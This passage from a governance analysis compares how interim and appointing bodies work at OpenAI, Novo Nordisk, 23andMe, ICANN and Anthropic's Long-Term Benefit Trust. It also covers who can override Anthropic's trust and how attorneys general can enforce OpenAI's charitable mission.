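Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the WilmerHale review, so D'Angelo did not supervise an investigation of a dismissal he had voted for. But the committee made its recommendation to the full board, where its members held two of the three votes. OpenAI reports that the committee recommended endorsing the decision to rehire Altman. His return was part of the agreement that had given Taylor and Summers their seats.

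On 8 March 2024 the board announced the result of the review and gave Altman a seat. It also elected three other directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the delivery company Instacart. OpenAI (2024) called these appointments a first step in expanding the board. The directors also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and created several committees.

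The enlargement came 108 days after the agreement and 100 days after the official reinstatement, which is quick for a board that had to recruit outsiders while overseeing an investigation. All three initial directors stayed, joined by Altman and the three people they had elected, so none of the seven members had been chosen independently of the November agreement.

Summers resigned in November 2025, two years after joining. Taylor and D'Angelo were still directors in mid-2026.

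### A foundation replaces a board in 24 days

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is controlled by a foundation, as OpenAI is. In October 2025 the company's directors and the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed over who should sit on the board. The directors wanted to add a few new skills and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted a more extensive change. Because the Foundation had a majority of the votes, the directors called a stockholders' meeting to decide, as Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October. The chair, the vice chair and five independent directors decided not to stand for election.

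The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the new board. At the meeting on 14 November, stockholders elected him and three others to serve until the annual meeting on 26 March 2026, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). The departing directors stayed until the November meeting, so the company had a working board throughout the 24 days before it.

Five of the new board's nine members had served on the old one, and four of those five were directors elected by employees. The Foundation's quarrel with the independent directors did not affect these seats, because employees fill them separately. Employee directors can therefore keep some knowledge of the company on the board when an appointing body replaces nearly everyone else.

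Sørensen told the meeting that his two tasks were to support the management's plan to make the company competitive again and to prepare for his successor. Novo Holdings, the Foundation's investment company, had announced that he would chair the board "for a limited period of time".

One proposed director, Mikael Dolsten, withdrew before the November meeting. The Foundation did not replace him and asked the incoming board to find two candidates for March in addition to one already chosen (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The temporary directors therefore helped choose the people who would join them.

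At the annual meeting, 132 days after their election, all four temporary directors were re-elected by stockholders, who also added three new directors, listed in Novo Nordisk (2026) as Helena Saxon, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira. Sørensen remained chair. His first term had a fixed end date, but the company did not announce when he would step down as chair. It also made Poul Weihrauch a board observer for a year, intending to nominate him as a director in 2027.

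### A board with only the chief executive left

All seven independent directors of the genetic-testing company 23andMe resigned with immediate effect on 17 September 2024. Anne Wojcicki, its co-founder and chief executive, wanted to take the company private. In a letter that 23andMe (2024) published, the directors said that after months of work she had not given them a fully financed proposal they could act on. They also cited her concentrated voting power and their wish to avoid a long dispute. She held 49 per cent of the company's shares, according to CFO Dive.

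After 23andMe's independent directors resigned, Wojcicki was the only director left. *Every single member of the board just resigned from DNA tester 23andMe* (Thier, 2024) describes her as looking for an entirely new board. By default she could fill the empty seats alone, so she could choose the successors of the directors who were meant to supervise her.

Three new directors joined 23andMe's board on 28 October, 41 days after the resignations (23andMe, 2024). All three were former finance chiefs (Fortune, 2024). They joined as regular rather than interim directors. The company replaced its pay policy for outside directors and approved $1 million in cash for each of them.

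Nasdaq had notified 23andMe that its board no longer had the majority of independent directors that the exchange requires, and the three appointments restored that majority. Nasdaq's independence tests do not count directors' fees, so the $1 million did not disqualify the new directors. Wojcicki's part in finding them did not disqualify them either. The rules did not test whether they were willing to oppose her, though they may have been.

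If directors of an AI developer resigned in a similar way, the danger would be greater during those 41 days than afterwards. Officers could keep releasing models under their existing authority, and a board with one member could not vote to stop them. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could still halt a release, because it belongs to the Foundation. Anthropic's safety committee consists of company directors, so it would have no members if they resigned together.

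### How ICANN's first directors moved their own end date

ICANN, the domain-name nonprofit, began in 1998 with an unelected board. The US government's plan for the organisation, known as the White Paper, had suggested that interim directors serve for a fixed period and then stay off the permanent board for another fixed period.

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1999) turned these suggestions into rules. Nine temporary "At Large" directors were to leave on 30 September 1999. The board could extend their terms once, by a two-thirds vote of all its members, but to no later than 30 September 2000. These directors could not return to the board for two years after their terms ended. The initial board generally needed the votes of two thirds of all its members to act, while later boards could act by a majority of the directors present at a meeting.

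The directors used the permitted extension in August 1999, according to ICANN's *Extension of Initial At-Large Directors' Terms*. In July 2000, they changed the bylaws so that five of the nine would stay until the annual meeting in November 2000 and the other four until the annual meeting in 2002. ICANN (2000) named the four in October and stated that the nine original directors had chosen them. The five therefore left 47 days after the old limit, and the four were due to leave more than two years after it. The two-year bar on returning did not prevent this, because extending a term delayed the start of the bar.

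Internet users were about to elect five of ICANN's nine At Large directors. ICANN kept the other four seats occupied because the board wanted nine At Large directors until 2002, according to its report of the July meeting (ICANN, 2000). Leaving those seats empty would have reduced the At Large share of the board from nine of nineteen directors to five of fifteen.

Andrew McLaughlin, ICANN's chief policy officer, told The Harvard Crimson (2000) that public interest groups had pushed hardest for the extension, and that none of the four directors was eager to stay. The law professor Michael Froomkin (2000), in *Beware the ICANN Board Squatters*, doubted this. He recalled that two of the groups McLaughlin named, Common Cause and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had worried that ICANN might never let users elect anyone to the four seats. They may have wanted ICANN to keep the seats without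 wanting the same people in them. The board could have met that concern by letting an outside body choose four new temporary directors.

Froomkin also complained that the board had extended the terms without notice. ICANN's own record partly supports him. Its staff had posted draft bylaw changes for more than a month, but the board then decided the draft needed changes, including a way to keep all nine seats filled. Under the new rules, At Large directors elected by users had to leave when their terms ended, even if nobody had replaced them, while the four original directors in At Large seats could stay until successors arrived.

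Karl Auerbach, one of the user-elected directors, voted in November 2000 against giving one of the four interim directors a seat on the board's executive committee. He argued on his website, CaveBear (2000), that directors who had let their one-year terms stretch to four years should be looking for ways to leave.

### ICANN's present rule for an interim board

The Empowered Community, a body made up of ICANN's main community organisations, can now recall every ICANN director except the president. The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, as amended in 2023, require the Community to name interim directors when it delivers the recall notice. It must then choose permanent successors within 120 days, and interim directors are eligible.

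Participants in drafting ICANN's bylaws wanted to avoid any period without a board, which they thought would threaten ICANN's operations and breach its legal obligations. In May 2016, Alan (2016) objected on ICANN's mailing list that the draft seemed to leave a five-day gap between the old board and the interim one. The bylaws now require the interim directors' names to arrive with the recall notice.

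The interim board has the ordinary powers of a board but must consult the chairs of ICANN's community organisations before making major decisions. It must also hold a community forum before it materially changes the organisation's strategy, policies or management, including by replacing the president. The board can skip consultation only when it must act urgently to protect the security or stability of the domain name system, or to the extent its fiduciary duties require.

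These limits apply only while interim directors make up a majority of the board. A full recall would produce a board of fifteen interim directors and the president. Once the community had replaced seven of the fifteen, the remaining eight would be only half of the sixteen-member board, and the duty to consult would end. By the same test, OpenAI's 2023 board would have counted as interim, because two of its three members were new. Novo Nordisk's would not have, because only four of its nine directors were new, even though the Foundation had just removed the chair, the vice chair and every independent director.

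ICANN's community does not appear to have used the recall power. Domain Incite's *Community revolts over ICANN’s auction proceeds power grab* reports that the Empowered Community has done little beyond approving directors and budgets. The further bylaw changes that ICANN's board approved in May 2026 concern other articles, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026). ICANN's interim-board rules are the most detailed of those compared here, but the only ones that have not been applied in a real case.

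| Board | Trigger | Who chose the new or temporary directors | Time to replacement | Limits on powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Dispute over Altman's dismissal | The outgoing directors, while negotiating his return | Enlarged after 108 days, with all three staying | None announced |
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | Disagreement between the board and the Foundation | The Foundation, through its majority of votes | 24 days to a new board, then 132 days to the next election | None announced |
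| 23andMe, 2024 | Resignation of all seven independent directors | By default, the chief executive as sole remaining director | 41 days | By default, a sole director could only fill seats |
| ICANN's first board | Creation of ICANN | Its organisers, in private | Planned for one year; about two years for five directors and four for the others | Two-thirds vote of all members |
| ICANN after a full recall | Recall of every director except the president | The Empowered Community | 120 days at most | Duty to consult, with exceptions |

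The cases are too few to establish what makes a replacement fast. Novo Nordisk had the clearest timetable and was the only company where a controlling shareholder outside the board decided how quickly directors were replaced. ICANN's first directors took the longest to replace, and they were the only interim directors who could rewrite the rule requiring them to leave.

### To whom interim directors answer

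Interim directors normally owe the same duties of care and loyalty as permanent directors, but they may never face an election in which they could be voted out for a poor decision. A director who wants no further term can halt a profitable model without worrying about keeping the seat, but could also approve a careless release and leave before its effects appear.

Whom interim directors answer to depends largely on which board they sit on. If OpenAI Group had an interim board, its members would answer to the Foundation. At Anthropic, interim directors in the trust's seats would answer mainly to the trustees, and those in the other three seats to the founders.

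No outside body votes on the OpenAI Foundation's directors, so nobody outside an interim board there could vote to replace it. OpenAI's initial board was in the same position in 2023, when the nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation. If its three directors had taken 300 days to enlarge the board instead of 108, nobody outside it could have voted to stop them.

A controlling holder solves this problem only if it is separate from the interim board. Sørensen chaired the foundation that made him chair of Novo Nordisk's board, so he was partly answering to himself. He promised to serve all stockholders and to listen to the minority, who could not have outvoted the foundation. Taylor likewise chairs both the OpenAI Foundation and the company whose directors the Foundation can remove.

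### Caretaker limits in a safety emergency

Organisations can limit interim directors in several ways, but most of the limits were designed for disputes over money or control. An AI developer would also need to know how these limits would work in an emergency.

Suppose an interim board of three has been in office for ten days when it learns, on a Monday morning, that criminals are breaking into hospital computers through an unknown software flaw. Staff suspect the attackers are using a model the company already sells. A newer, unreleased model could find and repair the flaw, but the attackers might also use it to find other flaws. The directors must decide by Tuesday night whether to withdraw the first model and whether to release the second.

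A fixed end date would not delay either decision, but it creates a risk if the term ends before successors take office. If interim directors must leave anyway, nobody can decide whether to restore the withdrawn model. The date has little effect if they can stay until they are replaced. ICANN's present bylaws require successors within 120 days, but they also keep interim directors in office until successors arrive and do not specify what happens if the community is late.

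The experience of ICANN's first board suggests that interim directors should not be able to extend their own terms. At OpenAI Group, the Foundation could grant extensions, and a charter could require the Foundation to get the California attorney general's consent before extending the term of its own interim board. Each extension could last 30 days and require a public list of the seats still to fill. This would keep someone in charge during an incident but make repeated extensions tedious.

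Interim directors who are about to leave may also defer hard decisions to their successors. This is fairly safe if they have already withdrawn a dangerous model, since the next board can restore it, but much less safe if the model stays on sale in the meantime.

A bar on irreversible acts would normally cover a sale of the company, a merger or a change to the charter. It would not cover either emergency decision, so the directors could still make both. A wider ban on anything that cannot be undone would treat the two models differently. The company could withdraw the first model on Tuesday and restore it the following week. If it released the second model through its own servers, it could cut off access later but could not undo any attack carried out with it in the meantime. If it published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone could keep a copy permanently.

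The wider ban would therefore favour halting over releasing. That is usually sensible for directors who have known the company for ten days, but here it could keep a repair tool from the hospitals. An exception for limited, revocable access would let the board give the new model to the software's maker and a few hospital security teams, log their use of it, and leave the decision on general release to the permanent board.

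An AI developer's caretaker rule should also prevent interim directors from abolishing a safety committee, deleting records of an incident or permanently transferring authority over releases to the chief executive. An ordinary caretaker rule might omit these protections. The Foundation's veto over asset sales and changes of mission would restrain an interim board at OpenAI Group, but an interim board of the Foundation itself would hold that veto.

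A duty to consult gives inexperienced directors access to people who know more. In the hospital case, the directors could speak to the safety committee's chair, the company's security staff and outside evaluators within a day. A public forum like ICANN's would take too long, and the attackers might learn from it what the company knew.

ICANN's exception for urgent security decisions would not work well here, because the directors could claim that releasing the new model was as urgent as withdrawing the old one. A developer could limit the exception to halts, so that interim directors could stop a model immediately and explain themselves afterwards but would have to consult the safety committee before any release, however urgent. ICANN's other exception, for fiduciary duties, is harder to limit, since the directors would initially decide what those duties require.

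The developer would need another exception for dismissing the chief executive. ICANN's interim board must normally consult the community before it replaces the president. If an AI developer's chief executive refused to withdraw a model that was helping attackers, a long consultation would leave the executive in charge during the most dangerous days. The board could at first transfer only the executive's authority over releases, then consult before dismissing the executive permanently.

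A board can publish its reasons after a decision without slowing the decision. ICANN's 1999 bylaws required the board to publish its reasons and each director's vote when it adopted policies that substantially affected the internet or outsiders. Directors could add their own statements. A similar record would let a permanent board see whether the interim board had withdrawn a model because of strong evidence or as a precaution, and whether anyone had disagreed.

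In the hospital case, a full explanation on Wednesday could teach other criminals how to exploit the flaw. The board could announce the withdrawal immediately, give its full reasons to the safety committee and the appointing body, and publish them once the hospitals had installed a fix. A deadline of, say, 60 days would prevent the board from citing security indefinitely, with an extension only if outside evaluators confirmed that the flaw was still open. Publication would still be a weak check on directors who were leaving anyway and cared little about their reputations.

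Interim directors who hope for permanent seats may avoid upsetting whoever chooses the permanent directors. If executives influence that choice, an interim director might hesitate to withdraw a best-selling model. A rule against taking a permanent seat removes that incentive but makes recruitment harder, because few people with the right knowledge will leave other work and accept legal responsibility for a developer for only four months. The rule would also force out directors who had just learned how the company's models behave under attack.

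OpenAI kept all three of its initial directors, Novo Nordisk's stockholders re-elected all four of theirs, and ICANN's present rules let interim directors become permanent. Banning this completely would go against common practice, and a narrower restriction would deal with most of the problem. Interim directors could be candidates for permanent seats, but they should have no vote on who fills any of them, and the appointing body should have to interview outsiders as well. Interim directors who are not chosen could stay for a month as non-voting observers, so that the new directors could ask them about decisions still in force, such as the withdrawal of the first model.

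## Choosing, replacing and overruling the people who appoint the board

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust choose the directors, and the members of each body choose their own successors. Stockholders have no say in who joins either body. But at Anthropic, a large enough group of stockholders can reportedly change the trust, or end its powers, without the trustees' consent.

### Anthropic's trustees since 2023

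Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which the company redesigned as a trust before the committee was due to elect a director. Anthropic's board then spent a year looking for the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees, according to Anthropic.

The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views. Morley and colleagues compare the arrangement to the board of a nonprofit hospital, and explain that short terms make the trustees reassess one another often. Consultation is weaker than a veto, but the trustees rely on the company for information and cooperation, so they would probably want a strong reason before appointing someone the chief executive opposed.

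| Period | Trustees | What changed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 5 | Anthropic announced the founding group: Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 | Matheny left to avoid conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he runs |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 | Christiano left to lead AI safety work at a US government institute |
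| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 | Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined |
| January to July 2026 | 3 | The former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined; Bahl and Robinson left |
| July to August 2026 | 4 | Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined |
| August to October 2026 | 3 | Cuéllar left for a job at Anthropic |
| Since October 2026 | 4 | The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined |

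The trust has not had its full five members since December 2023, and on average roughly a third of its seats have been vacant since then. It had three trustees each time Anthropic announced one of the four directors the trust has elected (Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan). If the trustees decide by simple majority, two of them were enough to make each choice.

Matheny and Christiano also had the most experience in AI and national security of the founding trustees. Nobody whose main work is AI safety research has joined since Christiano left. When Bahl and Robinson stepped down, Anthropic credited them with helping to establish the trust's role, and there is no public sign of a dispute.

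Cuéllar's departure is more worrying. He became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trust elected Liddell and Narasimhan during his seven months as a trustee. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him, but a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason not to annoy its executives. Nasdaq makes a company's former employees wait three years before they can count as independent directors, but there is no known equivalent wait for trustees who want to become employees.

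### Why these bodies choose their own members

The OpenAI Foundation's directors elect new directors. Two of the eleven, Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, were on the board before it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Bret Taylor joined under the agreement that ended the dispute, and the board has since elected the other eight. Altman got his seat back in March 2024, so he was a director when the board chose the six newest members: Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince and Christiano. OpenAI has not published how he voted or whether he abstained.

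Anthropic's chief executive advises on new trustees but has no vote on them. This separates the trust from management more clearly, although the company chose the founding trustees, including Shah, the trust's chair.

The main reason to let a body that appoints directors choose its own members is to prevent its capture by the interests it is meant to restrain. Investors can't become trustees by buying Anthropic's shares, and a government that wants a model released sooner can't dismiss a trustee. Members can also look for people who understand the mission, and an election among thousands of stockholders would be a poor way to find them.

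The same closed process means no outsider can correct trustees who become complacent or too friendly with management. Short terms may make this worse. Suppose three of five trustees usually side with the company and the other two don't. If every term ends within a year, the three can decline to re-elect both critics and choose allies instead. If terms lasted five years and one ended each year, replacing both critics this way could take almost five years. Annual re-election makes trustees answerable to each other, which helps them remove a colleague who neglects the job but may also let a majority remove one who keeps disagreeing with it.

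A company can also capture its trustees gradually, by influencing who joins them and what they learn. Managers can influence the selection of trustees without a vote if the existing trustees prefer candidates the managers are comfortable with.

### Changing the trust without its trustees

When Anthropic set up the trust, its lawyers provided several ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this last method "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. The required supermajority grew as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected that by then it would have less need to experiment and more at stake.

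The Financial Times reported in 2026 that the threshold was 85 per cent of voting power.

In the September 2026 version of Anthropic's charter, loops found no clause that would let other stockholders overrule the trust. That charter allowed the trust's Class T stock to become ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of other classes agreed. An earlier LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, had interpreted the previous charter similarly, as making the Class T stock permanent unless the trust gave it up.

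A charter that requires the trust's consent gives limited protection if outsiders can change who gives that consent. An amendment to the trust agreement might replace the trustees, instruct them to convert the share, or dissolve the trust. loops concludes that the way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Anthropic has probably used one of these methods already. If its nominating committee can now refuse the trust's seventh director, as the Associated Press reported, the trust has lost part of a right it held before the offering. Such a material change needed either the trustees' agreement or a stockholder supermajority, and it isn't clear which Anthropic obtained. If the trustees agreed, their reasons would be some of the best available evidence about their independence. There were only three trustees for most of the time between June,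 when Anthropic confidentially filed its draft prospectus, and October, when Stubbs joined.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required the company to give the trust five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock carrying at least half of the total votes. Issuing the founders' Class F share, which carried 50.1 per cent of the votes, would presumably have triggered this rule, but notice alone would not have let the trust block the share.

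### Who could reach the threshold

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The employees would probably do so through Class E stock, a new class that Anthropic planned to authorise when the offering closed. Anthropic says it will issue this stock to employees other than the co-founders. Holders have no right to dividends or other money, and they can vote "only on certain limited matters". The prospectus's opening description does not list those matters. Changes to the trust are the most likely to be among them, because Mowshowitz's conclusion is otherwise hard to explain.

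His summary does not give a threshold either, so it is unclear whether the reported 85 per cent threshold still applied after the offering, or which votes count toward it.

Suppose first that the rule requires 85 per cent of the general stockholder vote. The founders, who have 61.3 per cent if they vote together, would need another

85 − 61.3 = 23.7 per cent of the vote.

Other holders of Class A shares have 38.7 per cent between them, so the founders would need about 61 per cent of those votes. Unvoted shares count against the change under such a rule, so if a quarter of the other holders' shares went unvoted, the founders would need 82 per cent of the rest.

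To supply the missing votes through ordinary shares, employees would need to own about 3.6 billion Class A shares, worth roughly $400 billion at the opening price. That is nearly half the class, and venture investors and the public own much of it. So if Mowshowitz is right, either Class E stock adds many votes to the count or the new rule no longer depends on 85 per cent of the general vote.

A second possibility is that the rule counts only Class A shares. According to the list in Financial Express, the seven founders had about 1.7 billion of these at the end of September, including some stock options, which is around 22.7 per cent of the class. Everyone else has 77.3 per cent, so they cannot reach 85 per cent without votes from the founders.

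The rule might instead require separate approval from the founders, through their Class F share, and from employees, through Class E. Public investors would then have no part in the decision.

| Possible rule | Founders alone | Founders and employees | Everyone except the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent of the general vote | Not enough (61.3 per cent) | Enough if employees have 23.7 per cent | Not enough (38.7 per cent) |
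| 85 per cent of Class A shares | Not enough (22.7 per cent) | Enough if employees have 62.3 per cent | Not enough (77.3 per cent) |
| Separate approval by Class F and Class E | Not enough | Enough | Not enough |

Under all of these rules, the founders can't override the trust alone, and nobody else can override it while the founders jointly oppose doing so. As long as the founders hold the Class F share, the failsafe protects outside stockholders only when the founders agree with them, though Anthropic's lawyers described it in 2023 as protection for stockholders.

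The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. If they also gave up the votes, their combined share of the general vote would fall to about 52 per cent, and they would need the support of 69 per cent of the other votes instead of 61. Their share may fall by less, because a donor can keep the right to vote donated shares. Dario Amodei already votes shares held by two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

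### Employees as a check on the founders

If changing the trust requires the employees' approval, Class E stock is the closest thing either company has to a formal vote for its staff. It might be a safeguard, because many employees joined Anthropic for its mission and would hear both sides of a dispute between the founders and the trustees long before outside investors did. They could refuse to help founders who wanted to remove trustees for objecting to a dangerous model.

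In November 2023, about 93 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed a petition for Altman's return within three days of his dismissal. If Anthropic's employees supported its founders as strongly, even requiring nine tenths of them to agree would not protect the trust. Most would have heard the founders' account first, and many would own valuable shares.

The company also decides who is an employee, so it could change the result of a close vote by hiring or dismissing people, even for ordinary business reasons. Much would depend on details such as whether each employee has the same number of votes, whether the ballot is secret and whether people keep their votes after they leave.

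A public stockholder vote would take longer than a vote limited to founders and staff, because Anthropic would have to send out documents, explain the proposal and wait for investors to respond. The delay would give the trustees time to make their case and to replace directors if they thought it necessary. The smaller vote could be over before outsiders knew about it.

### If the Class T share lapses

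Anthropic's prospectus provides for the possibility that the Class T stock will cease to exist, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as quoted in a Reuters report carried by KSL. It also covers the possibility that someone outside the trust acquires the share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission.

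That protection is fairly weak, because a holder who cared only about profit could choose directors who gave the mission little weight.

Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, reports that once Founder LLC has had too few founders for 90 days, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' Class F share without paying for it. The whole process would take 540 days, or about a year and a half. The trust would keep its rights afterwards if the Class T share still existed.

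The table assumes that if the Class T share lapsed, stockholders in general would elect directors to the seats the trust had filled. Delaware law provides for this unless the charter sets another rule.

| Class T share | Class F share | Who would elect the directors |
|---|---|---|
| In force | In force | The trust elects the Class T directors, with the reported limit on the seventh; the founders control the other three seats |
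| In force | Ended | The trust elects the Class T directors; Class A holders elect the rest |
| Ended | In force | The founders control all seven seats |
| Ended | Ended | Class A holders elect everyone, in stages over three years |

The founders would gain the most if the trust lapsed while they still held the Class F share, because their 50.1 per cent would decide every seat. They would also have to approve any override, so the employees' role, if they have one, is more important than "certain limited matters" suggests. A rule that gave the trust's former seats to independent directors for a year or two would remove much of the founders' incentive to end the trust.

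### Is the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, questioned the whole arrangement because stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published the terms. If a few large investors held enough votes to do this, the trustees could act only when those investors did not object. Anthropic presented the trust as evidence that it would put safety before profit, but had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

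In a reply, Ozzie Gooen took a similar view of governance structures in general. He argued that few boards are very effective and that outsiders find it hard to tell which ones are, so people should expect mediocrity until they see strong evidence of something better. He also argued that a company should not get the benefit of the doubt just because such evidence is hard to publish.

Other readers objected to the word "powerless". Congress can override an American president's veto or remove the president from office, but the president still has power. Overruling the trust requires many people to agree, and they may fail to, or may decide that the publicity would do them too much harm. Once the charter became available and showed some of the thresholds, the debate shifted to who owned how many shares.

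Events since then support the milder criticism. The trust clearly has some power, since it has elected four directors, who were a majority of the board for a few weeks in 2026. But it has never publicly opposed the founders or investors on an important decision, so there is still no example of the kind Stein-Perlman asked for. The power to override the trust can also constrain trustees without being used, if they avoid choices that might provoke an override.

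Some kind of override is reasonable. Anthropic was trying something new, and permanent trustees with bad judgment could have damaged the company and its mission, with nobody able to correct them. Without one, investors would also have been reluctant to supply money. TIME reported that some investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, in November 2023 whether OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic, and that he told them it could not. But an override strong enough to reassure investors completely would also prevent the trustees from restraining them.

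### The unpublished agreements

The trust agreement would settle much of this argument, because it should contain the threshold for an override, any limits on who can become a trustee, and the procedure for re-electing one. A separate voting agreement may restrict whom the trust can elect as a director. Start-up investors often sign voting agreements to guarantee one another's board seats. These agreements normally end when a company goes public, so this one may have expired in November.

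Both agreements were still private when loops asked Anthropic to publish them in October 2026. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus later that month, and loops had hoped they would include the two agreements. Securities rules require companies to file any voting trust agreement, but that term usually means a trust that holds and votes other people's shares. Anthropic's trust owns its share, so the company could argue that the rule does not apply.

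Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. The known terms give the trust less power than that. It can receive warnings and choose directors, who could then vote to stop a decision. An agreement that readers have not seen could still give the trust a stronger power.

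Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, is a precedent for publishing such documents. Meta funds it through a trust, and the Oversight Board (2023) published an amendment to the trust agreement with a complete updated copy. Anyone can see which clauses changed, including one that the amendment deleted. The agreement also commits Meta to following the board's decisions on individual posts. Anthropic's trust controls something far more important, so the case for publication is stronger. Anthropic could black out confidential details about security or investors and still disclose who can overrule the trustees.

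### What makes an overseer active

The closest parallel to these bodies outside AI is the industrial foundation, a nonprofit that controls a business and usually chooses its own members. Industrial foundations are common in Denmark, where they control Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Earlier studies found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others, even though economists might expect foundations to be poor overseers because nobody on their boards gets rich if the company does well.

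The law professor Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen tried to explain this in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). They compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies, using data from 2003 to 2008. Their main measure, "managerial distance", was how separate a foundation's leadership was from the running of the company, including through separate boards. Companies with greater distance performed better.

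Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance from a company's management makes a foundation's board behave like an owner. People who help to run a company tend to defend its plans, which are partly their own, while those who only oversee it have to judge managers by results and find it easier to replace them. The study does not prove that distance caused the better performance, since well-run companies may be more likely to separate the two boards.

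By this measure, Anthropic has the better structure. None of its trustees is a director of the company, while nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation suggests that these nine will tend to see the Group's problems the way its managers do.

But overseers' distance from the company helps only if they can see its results. A Danish foundation gets most of its income from dividends, so it soon has less to give away if its company is badly run. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar signal because it owns shares, while Anthropic's trust has no such signal. Dividends would not reveal a neglected safety problem anyway, because a company can be very profitable until the day of a serious accident. Both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust therefore need information that the accounts don't contain.

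Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees have the right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. If the trustees asked for $20 million to have an outside laboratory repeat the safety tests on a new model, Anthropic could call the cost unreasonable, and the trustees would have to decide whether to contest this. A small staff of their own, whom Anthropic could not dismiss and who owned none of its shares, would strengthen the trustees' position.

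The public sees little of what the trustees do. Anthropic's first annual Public Benefit Report (2026) includes a closing commentary from them of about two pages. But an active overseer may work mostly in private, and a quiet year could mean that the company listened to it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also seemed passive to many outsiders until 2025, when it used its voting majority to change Novo Nordisk's board. The foundation also had an investment company with professional staff, and no other stockholders could overrule it.

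In Denmark, a public authority oversees foundations and can dismiss a foundation director who abuses the position or is plainly unfit for it. The foundation still chooses successors, but somebody outside it can intervene. The authority would not remove a director for being too cautious or passive.

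## Enforcement by attorneys general, courts and stockholders

If OpenAI's board neglects its mission and the body that appointed it does nothing, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can act, because a charity controls the company. No public office supervises Anthropic in the same way. Stockholders can sue either company's directors, but such suits are hard to bring and even harder to win.

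### Why charity law reaches OpenAI and not Anthropic

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too scattered to defend its purpose in court, so the law gives that job to the state. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In California, a statute on charitable trustees makes the attorney general mainly responsible for protecting charitable assets. The statute also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

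This authority covers only the OpenAI Foundation, but the Foundation's powers over OpenAI Group give the attorneys general some influence over the company's decisions. Not For Private Gain concluded in November 2025 that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The attorneys general have little power over decisions that the Foundation cannot control. Not For Private Gain (2025) had warned them in May that they lacked direct authority over a PBC board that put profit before purpose, unless it committed a crime.

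Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, with no charity controlling it. The term causes some confusion because California law uses it for a kind of nonprofit, which the state's attorney general supervises.

Anthropic's trust is not obviously a charity either, because a charitable trust must serve only charitable purposes and this one must also respect the company's pursuit of profit. An attorney general could argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is charitable in substance, but none is known to have tried.

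Public authorities can still apply general business law to Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies on 14 October 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The FTC is investigating whether AI companies put consumers at risk, but it has no mandate to examine whether Anthropic's trustees chose suitable directors.

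### The duties OpenAI accepted in October 2025

The memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the Group's mission
- a charter amendment that materially reduces the Foundation's Class N rights
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

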